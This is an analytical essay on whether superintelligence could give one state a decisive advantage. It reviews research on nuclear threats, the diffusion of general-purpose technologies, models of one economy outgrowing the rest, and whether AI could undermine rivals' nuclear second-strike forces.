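Most of the cases in these studies contain no nuclear threat. By Downes and Glaser's count, only 12 percent of the threats by nuclear-armed states in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data were nuclear. The figure is 17 percent for Kroenig's cases and 6 percent for Beardsley and Asal's. So the studies mostly test whether owning nuclear weapons helps a state in ordinary disputes. Sechser and Fuhrmann acknowledge this and say they include all the threats because they wanted to test the common belief that nuclear weapons always matter.

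Downes and Glaser found only ten cases since 1945 of a demand for change backed by an open or implied threat of nuclear attack. They published a revised version of the study, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, in June 2026. The table is based on their working paper.

| Year | Threat by | Target | Demand | Could the target have seen it coming? | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
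| 1945 | United States | Japan | Surrender | No | Yes |
| 1956 | Soviet Union | Britain, France | Leave the Suez Canal area | No | No |
| 1958 | Soviet Union | United States, Britain, France | Leave West Berlin | Yes | No |
| 1961 | Soviet Union | United States, Britain, France | Leave West Berlin | Yes | No |
| 1962 | United States | Soviet Union | Remove missiles from Cuba | Partly | Yes |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Return to border talks | Yes | No |
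| 1969 | Soviet Union | China | Same demand, second threat | Yes | Yes |
| 1969 | United States | Soviet Union, North Vietnam | End the Vietnam War | Yes | No |
| 1973 | United States | Egypt | Withdraw a request for American and Soviet troops | No | No |
| 2001–02 | India | Pakistan | Stop supporting militants and hand over suspects | Yes | No |

Three of the ten threats worked. Britain and France left Suez, and Egypt withdrew its request, but Downes and Glaser think they very probably did so for other reasons. If the ten were a random sample of possible nuclear threats, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. That range includes the 32 percent success rate that Sechser and Fuhrmann found for states without nuclear weapons.

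Downes and Glaser think the pattern of results matters more than the success rate. A state that expects a nuclear threat and isn't very determined usually gives way or avoids the crisis early on. The remaining targets are about as strong and determined as the state threatening them, so the size of that state's arsenal no longer predicts the result. A large nuclear advantage should help against a target that didn't expect the threat and so had no chance to back out earlier, as it did against Japan, which didn't know the bomb existed.

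### Concessions that leave no record

If a state gives way before anyone threatens it, none of these data sets will record a successful threat. Even a modest number of such cases would change the picture. Suppose that a share q of the states that might receive a threat from a nuclear power give in quietly beforehand, and that nobody does this for a non-nuclear power. The remaining threats succeed at Sechser and Fuhrmann's rates. Nuclear and non-nuclear powers then do equally well overall if

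q + (1 − q) × 0.20 = 0.32,

so q = 0.15. If more than 15 percent of targets give in early, the nuclear power does better, despite its worse record of open threats. For a nuclear monopoly, with rates of 16 and 33 percent, the figure is about 20 percent.

There are reasons to doubt that so many targets give in early. Sechser and Fuhrmann allowed for silent concessions by jointly estimating the chance that a state makes a threat and the chance that the threat works, and their result hardly changed. Downes and Glaser argue that a target has little reason to concede early, since the threat may never come and the target can usually still give in if it does. They also think other states would notice a concession important enough to be worth a nuclear threat, and they know of no such concession.

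Success rates also don't measure how much each state demanded. A nuclear power that demanded a province and got it one time in five would have a worse record than a weaker state that demanded a border post and got it one time in three, but it would gain more. Reviewers in the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable also point out that ambitious states and those in dangerous surroundings are more likely to build nuclear weapons. Such states may face harder disputes than others do.

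Deterrence is even harder to measure, because a success is an event that doesn't happen. The Soviet Union did not invade western Europe during the American monopoly. The bomb may have prevented an invasion, or Stalin, whose country had just lost more than 20 million people, may never have planned one. Nuclear weapons may also protect a state while it takes something by conventional means, and a count of threats would miss much of that advantage. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, gives the example of Russia in Ukraine, where fear of escalation could deter others from resisting.

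### From a few bombs to a monopoly on research

The United States could have slowed Soviet physicists with its bombs only by dropping them, and the bombs did not help American scientists invent the next weapon. A state that alone had superintelligence would have a monopoly over research capacity, which it could use to improve its defences, weapons and economy at once, and perhaps to extend its lead. The number of copies might also grow faster than the bomb stockpile did, because software is easy to copy, although each running copy needs chips and electricity. The United States lost its monopoly before its bombs were plentiful, but a state with superintelligence might have many copies while it still had a monopoly.

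Sechser and Fuhrmann's reasons why nuclear threats failed also apply less well to superintelligence, which could make threats more believable by allowing smaller punishments. But most of the non-nuclear threats in their data failed too, including many from states with strong conventional forces. Even a target that believed a threat could still refuse if it thought the demand was worse than the punishment.

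The success against Japan would be difficult to repeat. It depended on a secret weapon, an enemy close to defeat and two attacks that proved the weapon worked. A state could perhaps keep a superintelligence secret until a crisis, but rival states already discuss the possibility of superintelligence and watch one another's AI projects. Unlike Japan, a nuclear-armed rival could also retaliate.

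## What the spread of general-purpose technologies shows

Atomic bombs can do little except explode, so the United States had few ways to profit from being the only country that had them. Electricity has thousands of uses, and the countries that used it most widely gained the most from it. People who expect AI to resemble electricity think that even a state with superintelligence would have to use it routinely for years in factories, laboratories and armies to gain its advantage.

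### Why the inventor doesn't always win

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding asks why some great powers gained more than others from the same inventions. Ding thinks how widely a country spreads a general-purpose technology through its economy matters more than the common explanation that the winner dominated the fastest-growing new industries and collected the profits before anyone else could enter. Spreading the technology takes large numbers of ordinary engineers, not just a few brilliant inventors, and schools and professional bodies to train them in standard methods that they can carry from one industry to another.

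Ding compares the two explanations across three industrial revolutions. In the first, the usual explanation for Britain's rise is its lead in cotton textiles, while Ding credits its many mechanics, who could build and adapt machines for almost any trade. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the new chemical industry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes, yet the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which American manufacturers adopted in one industry after another. In the 1980s, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that it never did because American universities had trained far more people who could put computers to use elsewhere in the economy.

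The German and Japanese cases are the most useful, because the two explanations predict different winners. But three revolutions are a small sample, and the countries differed in other ways. The United States had a huge home market, for example, and Japan suffered a financial crash. Ding adds a statistical analysis to the case studies. In Good Authority's podcast episode *Who will win the AI race?* (2025), he applies the same argument to the United States and China, saying the race depends less on innovation than on implementation.

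### Electricity in the armed forces

The military version of this argument draws heavily on Michael Horowitz's book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), which Mitre cited to the senators. Horowitz argues that a military's ability to adopt an innovation depends on how much the innovation costs and how much the organisation must change. The Royal Navy pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the American and Japanese navies did more to build their fleets around it.

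A carrier is one kind of weapon, not a general-purpose technology. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, define a general-purpose technology by its room for continual improvement, its many different uses across many industries, and its dependence on changes in other technologies. Screws don't qualify because, although almost every industry uses them, they only fasten things. Electricity does qualify, yet Ding and Dafoe point out that a review of 60 cases of military innovation never mentions it. The electric motor shows why changes in other technologies matter. A factory that only replaced its steam engine with a motor saved little energy, and the large gains came after factories gave each machine its own motor. The first industrial dynamo dates from the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

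Armed forces also adopted electricity piecemeal. French forces used searchlights during the Prussian siege of Paris, and the telegraph helped Prussia mobilise quickly in 1870. By 1914 about half the ships in the British battle fleet had a central director who could fire the ship's guns together with one electric trigger. Many of these improvements were minor on their own. Electricity also strengthened armies indirectly, by making the factories that supplied them more productive. Ding and Dafoe cite work by the political scientist Michael Beckley, who found that countries with more productive economies fought more effectively across hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987.

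Nobody could have planned most of this at the start. People first used steam engines only to pump water out of mines, and an American government survey in the late 1940s estimated that about 100 mainframe computers would meet the country's needs. The owner of a new general-purpose technology therefore doesn't know which use will be worth most, and can't find out while holding the technology in reserve.

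Ding and Dafoe argue that general-purpose technologies favour armed forces with a strong civilian industry behind them. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too small to take full advantage. Its electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. To test whether the problem was electricity or Russia's general backwardness, they compare electricity with the submarine, which arrived in the same period and was at least as disruptive but had only a few uses. If Russia could keep pace with Britain in submarines while falling behind in electrification, conservative admirals or a poor treasury would be a less likely explanation. The comparison is sensible, but it relies heavily on one technology and one pair of countries.

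Electricity also made possible something close to a decisive act. During the First World War the British decoded a telegram in which the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, proposed an alliance with Mexico against the United States. Its publication helped bring the United States into the war. Decoding that one message probably helped Britain more than all its searchlights did, but it required cables, radio stations and trained codebreakers. A state that uses a technology everywhere may sometimes find that it has also built a capability worth using once.

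Ding and Dafoe argue that buying one dynamo does not electrify an army. On their view, a country with more engineers and data centres could keep its lead in using AI even if models that anyone can download catch up with the leading ones. They disagree with Horowitz's 2018 suggestion that, if commercial research drives AI, advances might reach militaries around the world so quickly that first-mover advantages become hard to maintain. Horowitz added that this might not happen if the most important military uses come only from military research, or if the cost of computing excludes all but the richest countries.

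### Replacing what the enemy destroys

War adds a practical reason for sustained use, because the other side keeps destroying things. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, Weisiger (2025) expects an AGI to do less for the first military to have one than most writers on wonder weapons do.

He doubts, first, that intelligence alone can win wars. Competent opponents avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist will sometimes lose to them, just as nobody can reliably beat a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses at random. Germany's plan for conquering France in 1940 was brilliant but also a gamble, because the attacking army could have been cut off if French and British generals had reacted sooner. An AGI might find the best available gamble, but that gamble could still fail. Against well-prepared defences, it might find the way through with the fewest losses,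 but those could still include a great many lives and vehicles.

Speed is a more plausible advantage, since swarms of drones under AGI control could overwhelm a defence before people could respond. But in Ukraine both sides have countered drones with jamming and even nets, and any system that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target. Weisiger concludes that an AGI-equipped military would have to replace its equipment constantly, and that the rate of resupply would limit what it could do.

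Resupply can quickly outweigh a head start. Suppose two armies each lose 30 percent of their drones every month. The first starts with 100,000 drones and builds 10,000 a month, while the second starts with 20,000 and builds 20,000 a month. Each army's stock eventually settles at its monthly production divided by its loss rate, which is about 33,000 drones for the first army and 67,000 for the second. The second army has more drones after four months. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the first army hasn't already won by then, which is what a single decisive act would try to achieve.

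Weisiger accepts that the gap between militaries that use AI well and those that don't would widen. The Iraq War had already shown what happens when an unprepared army fights a conventional war against an elite one. His claim is about advanced opponents, and it holds only if factories and supply lines keep working at roughly their present speed. Aschenbrenner's robot factories would loosen that limit by producing millions of interceptors.

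### How firms adopt AI

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform economies over decades. They would call electricity a normal technology too, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building useful products and from the still slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. A hospital can't adopt a diagnostic system as fast as a laboratory can improve it, because someone must test it, train the staff and decide who is responsible for its mistakes. On this view, a sudden jump in what the best model can do would not produce an equally sudden jump in its owner's power.

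Adoption can be slow even when it is steady. If a fifth of firms used AI and the share rose by half a percentage point a month, it would take five years to reach half. Firms counted as users can also make very little use of AI. The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they use it, and a firm that uses a chatbot to draft letters counts the same as one that has reorganised its whole business. The results therefore show how widely AI has spread, but very little about how extensively each firm uses it.

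McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2025* suggests that widespread use of AI is often shallow. Nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of the business, but only 39 percent reported any effect on the whole organisation's operating profit. The figures are self-reported, and profit can be a poor guide to a technology's value because competition may lead companies to pass the benefit on to customers.

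A tool that speeds up one task may also speed up production as a whole by much less. Suppose writing code takes up 36 percent of the time a software company needs to produce a release. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, the company can produce 30 percent more releases in the same time. Even instantaneous coding would allow only 56 percent more, because deciding what to build and testing it would still take as long as before.

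The surveys and the example concern current AI, which people have to install, supervise and fit into their existing work. A superintelligence might also do the testing and reorganising, which would speed up the other 64 percent. But it could not force customers to want more software, so demand might become the limit instead.

### How one country could outgrow the rest

The strongest reply to the argument from slow diffusion is that advantage does come from use, but the use is likely to compound much faster. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers a country that leads in AI and grows until every other economy is tiny beside it, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. The essay calls its conclusions tentative.

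Economic growth in recent history has been roughly exponential. If two economies both grow by 3 percent a year, the one that starts 50 percent larger stays 50 percent larger. Forethought expects this to change once machines can do both mental and physical work, because a country could then use its output to build more workers, which would produce still more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. In the essay's simplest model, each country's growth rate is proportional to its size, so the larger economy grows faster and pulls further ahead.

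At 3 percent growth, an economy that is 50 percent larger than another is about 14 years ahead of it. Forethought calculates that if both follow the same accelerating path, with the smaller one always 14 years behind, the leader is seven doublings ahead once output doubles every two years. That makes it 128 times as large, with more than 99 percent of their combined output.

In general, if the leader is L years ahead and output doubles every D years, the leader is

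2^(L/D)

times as large as the follower. The table applies this formula to some shorter leads and faster growth.

| Output doubles every | Leader's share if 14 years ahead | If 2 years ahead | If 6 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years (3% growth) | 60% | 51% | 50% |
| 2 years | 99% | 67% | 54% |
| 6 months | over 99.9% | 94% | 67% |
| 1 month | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 98% |

To reach 99 percent, the leader must stay almost seven doublings ahead, which would take much more than a modest acceleration. In a RAND growth model covering 2025 to 2045, embracing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. A country that kept that margin for 20 years over a rival that started at the same size would end up about twice as large, or only about one doubling ahead. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect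 AGI to accelerate growth significantly, but finds it plausible that, near the limits of technology, even physical infrastructure could double in weeks.

Trade among other countries makes it harder for a leader to outgrow them. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If all other countries traded freely with each other, they would form an economy three times its size, which would outgrow it. So a country, or a group of allies, needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Forethought notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's would go from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73 percent of the total. China, starting from a ratio of 1:4, would have two thirds.

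The comparison with Britain is less encouraging than it looks. Britain started from a small share, and an eightfold gain is easier for a small economy than for one already the world's largest. Britain also did not outgrow the world. Other countries copied its machines, and in Ding's account the United States overtook it by spreading new ones more widely.

### Whether rivals could keep up

Forethought is most worried by the objection that followers can copy the leader. Once growth is fast, the results in the table depend entirely on the lead in years, which copying shortens. A follower can skip the failed experiments and adopt only what worked. China's DeepSeek built its R1 model partly on training techniques from American companies, and Forethought thinks even OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Chips and robots are harder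 still to protect, because a buyer can take them apart.

The leader would also have strong reasons to sell. An American superintelligence could design better robots, but much of the world's machinery, raw materials and factory labour is elsewhere. Forethought describes an American system instructing workers in German factories to make the robots. If several American AI companies compete for the contract, the German firms might keep most of the gains. The robots would then build more robots there, so most of the new industry could end up outside the country that invented the technology.

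Some losses from giving up trade seem bearable if growth is fast enough. No country can currently make advanced semiconductors by itself, and without the Dutch firm ASML, an American manufacturer would have to rediscover how to build the machines that print chips. Forethought imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts everyone's output to a third. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and could recover quickly if its economy doubled every year. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

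Preventing technology from spreading would take a much larger effort. The American government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales, and might have to exclude friendly democracies. Forethought thinks such an effort could happen if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies extended their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. Otherwise, it expects technology to spread a good deal.

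A commenter on the forum version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, expects secrets to become much easier to keep. Once AI systems do the research, no human employee will know anything worth stealing, and a foreign government can't place a human spy in a company staffed entirely by AIs. The commenter thinks even a small nation could outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and others neither attacked it nor imposed a severe embargo. This is a good argument about laboratory secrets, but it applies less to technology in products already sold abroad, such as a robot in a German factory.

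Slow diffusion can therefore support either side of the debate. If a superintelligence takes decades to spread within the leading country, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, that country's growth accelerates late or hardly at all. But if it spreads quickly at home and slowly abroad, the leader keeps its head start while its economy speeds up. Ding and Dafoe's evidence on Russia suggests that countries can differ in this way, but Britain also electrified slowly, so neither country shows what very fast adoption would look like.

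Forethought asks whether a single company could monopolise the best AI and then build more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion of it. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would pass that figure in nine months. Forethought considers this unlikely, and elsewhere estimates a doubling time of about a year soon after AGI. It now thinks faster doubling is plausible if AI has first improved its own software very rapidly.

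### A simulation of widening leads

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study, models the contest between copying and compounding. Two economies, a leader and a follower, differ in the quality of their AI and in how widely they deploy it. Call the quality gap x and the deployment gap z. Once the head start has faded, and if there is enough hardware, the gaps change according to

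dx/dt = λₓx + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z.

The two λ terms describe what happens to each gap on its own. A negative value means that the follower is catching up. The term β measures how much wider use improves the technology, and ρ how much better technology increases its use. If both λ values are negative, the gaps still grow when

βρ > λₓλ_z.

Suppose each gap alone would shrink at a rate of 20 percent a year. The right-hand side is then 0.04, and the lead grows if β and ρ are both 0.25, since their product is about 0.06. Wide use can thus sustain a lead even while rivals are copying. If λₓ is positive, the technology gap widens by itself, which Sytsma treats as a sign of an intelligence explosion. The full model adds limits on hardware and lets the richer economy invest more in hardware.

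Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different assumptions, giving the leader a head start of between three months and two years. The economies converged in about a fifth of the runs. In roughly half, the leader was at least 100 times richer within 20 years. These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for λₓ. Drawing it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50 meant that about five in eight runs assumed an intelligence explosion from the start, and those runs produced 1,942 of the 2,024 cases in which the leader became at least 100 times richer.

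The remaining 82 cases are more informative about continuous use. They come from about 1,500 runs without an intelligence explosion, so only around one in twenty such runs led to a hundredfold gap. In 80 of the 82, the leader pulled away by reinvesting its income in hardware. In the other two, the feedback between wider use and better technology was enough by itself. In this model, ordinary diffusion can make a lead last and grow, but it seldom produces overwhelming dominance within 20 years unless AI also accelerates its own improvement.

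The cause of the gap also affects whether a follower can stop it. Sytsma tested policies that restrict the leader's access to chips and slow its construction of infrastructure, starting once the leader was five times richer. At medium strength, these prevented a hundredfold gap in 68 percent of the extreme cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6 percent of those with one. A government that feared an intelligence explosion would want to act before it could be sure it faced one, and the same pressure makes MAIM dangerous.

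The model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, that it works reliably and that nobody loses control of it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) questions the assumption of reliability. It applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are normal in complex technological systems, and argues that even a modest advantage in coping with AI accidents could compound over time. Using superintelligence throughout an economy would also expose every part of that economy to its failures.

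### Dominance without a decisive act

If Forethought is right, continuous use of superintelligence could itself give a state a decisive strategic advantage, so the state would largely not have to choose between everyday use and overwhelming power. It would not need to attack anyone, because its advantage would consist of factories, power stations and computers already in use. These might later make a threat or a single attack much easier to carry out.

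This would only partly support the comparison of AI with electricity. People who make that comparison expect the gains to go to whoever spreads the technology most widely, whereas the leading country in Forethought's scenario uses it everywhere at home and restricts it abroad. That strategy is somewhat exclusive, like a nuclear monopoly, and it could run for years, visible to rivals with reason to sabotage it. Forethought deliberately leaves out whether other countries would intervene by force. An economy a hundred times larger than its rival's could build far more of almost everything, but Fearon doubts that wealth alone would let it defeat a state that could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

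## Whether AI could disarm a nuclear-armed rival

A rival with nuclear missiles can still destroy a state's cities, whether that state pulls ahead through one leap in technology or through years of faster growth. A single decisive act against that rival must therefore prevent retaliation. A threat doesn't have to, but the rival can answer with a nuclear threat. According to LawAI, the winner of the AI race will not "rule the world" if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, but if AGI undermines deterrence, the danger is grave whoever wins, because states will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

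In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, analysts at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describe three ways to prevent a rival's second strike. The attacker could find and destroy all of the rival's weapons, disable the command systems that would order retaliation, or shoot down whatever the rival launches. It would probably combine these, so that a good missile defence could stop missiles from the few launchers it failed to destroy.

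### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them, in an ocean full of other noise. Modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Winter-Levy says one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a single survivor could retaliate with enough force to make the attacker's victory worthless.

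AI might help find missile submarines by combining faint signals that mean little separately, such as sounds, small magnetic disturbances and satellite radar images of wakes. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues warned in *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) that evading new sensors might prove "insuperable" for these submarines.

Two later studies disagree. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that the only proposed improvement that helps is using AI to process the sounds that listening devices pick up, and that the gain is incremental. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. He argues that better signal processing can't fully make up for quieter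 submarines and a noisier ocean, because a detector sensitive enough to catch more submarines also raises more false alarms.

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when submarines are rare. As an invented example, suppose the search area is divided into a million patches, with submarines in ten of them. A detector that recognises 99 percent of the submarines and gives a false alarm in only one empty patch in a thousand would report about 1,010 submarines, of which about 1,000 don't exist. The attacker could check each report with a second kind of sensor, but the defender can add false signals, for instance by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

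The attacker must also follow each submarine until the strike. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is far more optimistic about finding submarines, but he accepts that satellites would reveal them only temporarily and that underwater drones would have to track them. Winter-Levy doubts that this is practical because it would take an enormous number of drones, most drones have little endurance, and some would have to operate in waters where the rival could sabotage them.

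Cote (2019) points out that how vulnerable missile submarines are depends on whose they are, who is hunting them, and where. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Russia and China keep theirs closer to home in protected areas called bastions, where their own aircraft, mines and attack submarines threaten any intruder. Stefanick argues that new sensors are easier to install and maintain near home, so the technology that might expose submarines will first help to protect them. The main danger to submarines in a bastion is American attack submarines, of which there were 96 in 1985 and 50 in 2022.

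An advantage in tracking could still last for years, as the American advantage in tracking Soviet submarines did during the Cold War. But according to Winter-Levy, even then the United States could not have found enough of the submarines for a disarming strike.

### Mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels or under netting and move between hiding places. AI seems better suited to finding these. Satellites already collect more images than human analysts can examine, and a program that recognises launchers could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to watch or bomb. Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson argue, according to a War on the Rocks article, that few images of launchers exist to train such a program. That objection now looks weaker because, as Winter-Levy points out, China parades its launchers through Beijing and anyone can find photographs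 of them.

The countermeasures are cheap. A defender can put netting over roads, build dummy launchers, dig tunnels, and move its real launchers at night or under cloud. In a crisis it could also shoot down satellites, though that would be very provocative. Most of these steps don't require advanced AI, so even a state far behind in AI could take them. Any improvement in tracking might last only until the defender built enough dummies and tunnels.

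Surprise would make the attacker's task easier. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, notes that in peacetime both countries keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, where they are fixed targets. But a government that fears an attack can disperse its launchers, although moving nuclear weapons in a hurry makes accidents more likely.

### Command systems

An attacker that couldn't find every weapon might instead block the order to fire them. The American command network has more than 150 systems, including warning satellites, radars, mobile command posts and radio links. AI wouldn't help much against some parts of such networks. For example, a bunker 700 metres underground may survive a direct nuclear hit, so knowing its location is of little use to an attacker.

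Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to help disarm a nuclear-armed rival, and also the hardest to assess. The rival's network almost certainly has flaws, but the attacker would probably need lasting access to it, which the defender might discover and mistake for the start of a war. The attacker could test its malware only on a copy of a network it had never fully seen. Pimpale thinks a disarming strike could become feasible, but considers it unlikely that anyone could hack a warning system outright. He expects AI to be more useful for causing confusion and delay.

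Disabling a rival's communications would also have only a temporary effect. James Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, says that the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the rival restored its communications. He recommends isolating the networks more rigorously from the outside world and using printed tables of random codes for messages that must travel by radio.

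Cutting off a rival's leaders from their forces may not prevent retaliation. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if the leadership was gone.

### Missile defence

A missile shield would have to track hundreds of objects travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, distinguish warheads from decoys and hit the warheads in less than half an hour. AI might help to recognise decoys and design cheaper interceptors. But it would have to learn what decoys look like from the rival's missile tests, and the rival could make those tests misleading.

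Present missile defences are far from sufficient. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of a hit. If it fired four at each incoming warhead and misses were independent, it would stop each one about 96 percent of the time. The 44 interceptors would cover eleven warheads, and the chance of stopping all eleven would be 63 percent. Winter-Levy says the United States is considering spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

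Interceptors in orbit could hit missiles soon after launch, before they release any decoys. But the interceptors circle the Earth, so only a few are near a given launch site at any time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 interceptors. A rival could overwhelm the system by launching many missiles from the same area. It would also have time to prepare, since even the Trump administration's optimistic schedule for its Golden Dome missile shield was three years.

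Even a perfect missile shield might not protect an attacker, since, as Fearon points out, a rival could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country or deliver them from the sea. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. The shield's owner would have to keep improving it for as long as rivals looked for ways around it.

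### One attempt at something nobody can test

Fearon thinks these obstacles would remain even with superintelligence. He uses "AGI" for everything from current models to systems far beyond human ability, so his argument doesn't depend on AI progress stopping. But he refuses to assume that AI can do anything the laws of physics allow. Under that assumption, anyone could answer each proposed defence by imagining a new power that defeats it, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research immediately. He asks instead what a superintelligence would struggle to do.

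An AI would struggle to be sure that a plan to disarm a nuclear-armed rival would work, because the plan could be carried out only once. No state can rehearse destroying another's nuclear arsenal, so the AI could not improve with experience as a system that manages air traffic can. The attack would require thousands of uncertain steps by sensors, missiles, software and people, and almost all of them would have to go right. The AI could run simulations, but they would rest on assumptions and incomplete information. Fearon argues that it would be very difficult to tell whether the AI's forecasts were better than human ones or badly misleading.

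A state could test parts of such a system, for example by tracking its own submarines or by having one team hide dummy launchers while another looked for them. Successful tests would give its leaders some confidence in the system, but they would not show how the rival's real forces would behave under attack. Lalwani asks her listeners to imagine telling a president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe this strongly enough to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons.

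The defender can also make its behaviour impossible to predict. In Fearon's example, a general chooses between several lines of attack by tossing a coin in private. No AI can anticipate the choice before the order goes out, because it lacks the detailed physical information needed to predict the toss. A submarine captain could choose a patrol route in the same way, but a sensor might still find the submarine once it had arrived. Decoys help by giving the attacker many more objects to investigate.

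A nuclear-armed state could hide its weapons elsewhere if the usual places became unsafe. Fearon mentions remote orbits and the seabed, and relays a colleague's suggestion that missile submarines could operate in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where no enemy submarine could follow them. Some of these options would be costly or dangerous.

Fearon allows one large exception, an AI that could control the minds of a country's leaders or of the officers responsible for its weapons. Such an AI would defeat all these precautions. He considers this fanciful, and adds that if it happened, nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems.

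### Limits on computation

The attacker has to work out which signals from different sensors come from the same object, a task known as sensor fusion. According to Fearon, RAND researcher Edward Geist argues in his book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that this task may be computationally intractable even for quantum computers, and that the defender can make it arbitrarily harder by adding decoys.

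Such problems can grow quickly. Suppose two satellites each photograph 20 similar trucks at different times. There are 20! (about 2.4 × 10¹⁸) ways to match the trucks between the two pictures, although good algorithms can find the best match without trying them all. Adding a picture from a third satellite raises the number of combinations to about 6 × 10³⁶, and computer scientists know of no method guaranteed to find the best match quickly in every such problem.

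That guarantee concerns the worst cases, and programs often find good answers to such problems. Winter-Levy thinks sensor fusion is very hard but isn't sure he would go as far as Geist. The objection about missing information is probably stronger, because no computer can recover a signal that the sensors never picked up. An approximate answer could help an attacker narrow a search, but an attacker who had to destroy every launcher would need to know which errors remained.

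Geist also thinks AI may help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his idea of AI as a "fog of war machine" that makes deception more effective. A defender could use AI to design decoys and false radio traffic to mislead the attacker's system. If both sides had similar AI, nuclear weapons might become no easier to find.

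### Why the obstacles might not last

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, two American political scientists, have argued that disarming strikes are becoming more feasible. In 2006 they warned that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending. Their work that year modelled a surprise American attack on Russia, though Pimpale says it made several optimistic assumptions. In 2017 they found that missiles had become far more precise than during most of the Cold War, and argued that better sensors were making weapons harder to hide. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* reports that they renewed their 2006 warning seventeen years later.

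A more accurate missile can destroy a silo with a smaller warhead, which produces less fallout. Drawing on this work, Pimpale suggests that future weapons could reduce the expected deaths from an attack on a nuclear arsenal from millions to tens of thousands. Leaders might then be more willing to consider such an attack. But precision helps most against silos, whose locations are known, and doesn't help find submarines.

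Pimpale argues more broadly that many of the obstacles come from cost rather than physics. If one side can add a missile for $1 million and the other needs a $10 million interceptor to counter it, the defender loses the spending race. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the engineering, testing paperwork and management in military industry, cutting costs by a factor of about ten. If an interceptor then cost $100,000, the defender could easily afford more of them.

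Pimpale's figures don't quite support a fall in the interceptor's price from $10 million to $100,000, which is a factor of one hundred. A factor of ten would only bring it to the same price as the missile. His evidence comes from two rocket launch companies, which spend 31 to 51 percent of their money on production and the rest on research, development and administration. If AI made everything except production free, their costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. A factor of ten would also require production to become 68 to 80 percent cheaper. Pimpale argues that much production spending is itself for engineers' work or for components with high development costs, and that defence contractors have more paperwork to eliminate. This could close some of the gap, and a superintelligence might also discover a much better design.

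The attacker's speed might matter more than its costs. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to build the necessary systems. The defender would respond, but the attacker could answer each countermeasure faster. Winter-Levy and Lalwani agree that much depends on whether AI progress gives a state new advantages faster than its rivals can adapt. They think very rapid progress could create dangerous periods of vulnerability, though governments would still need time to test new systems and change their military plans.

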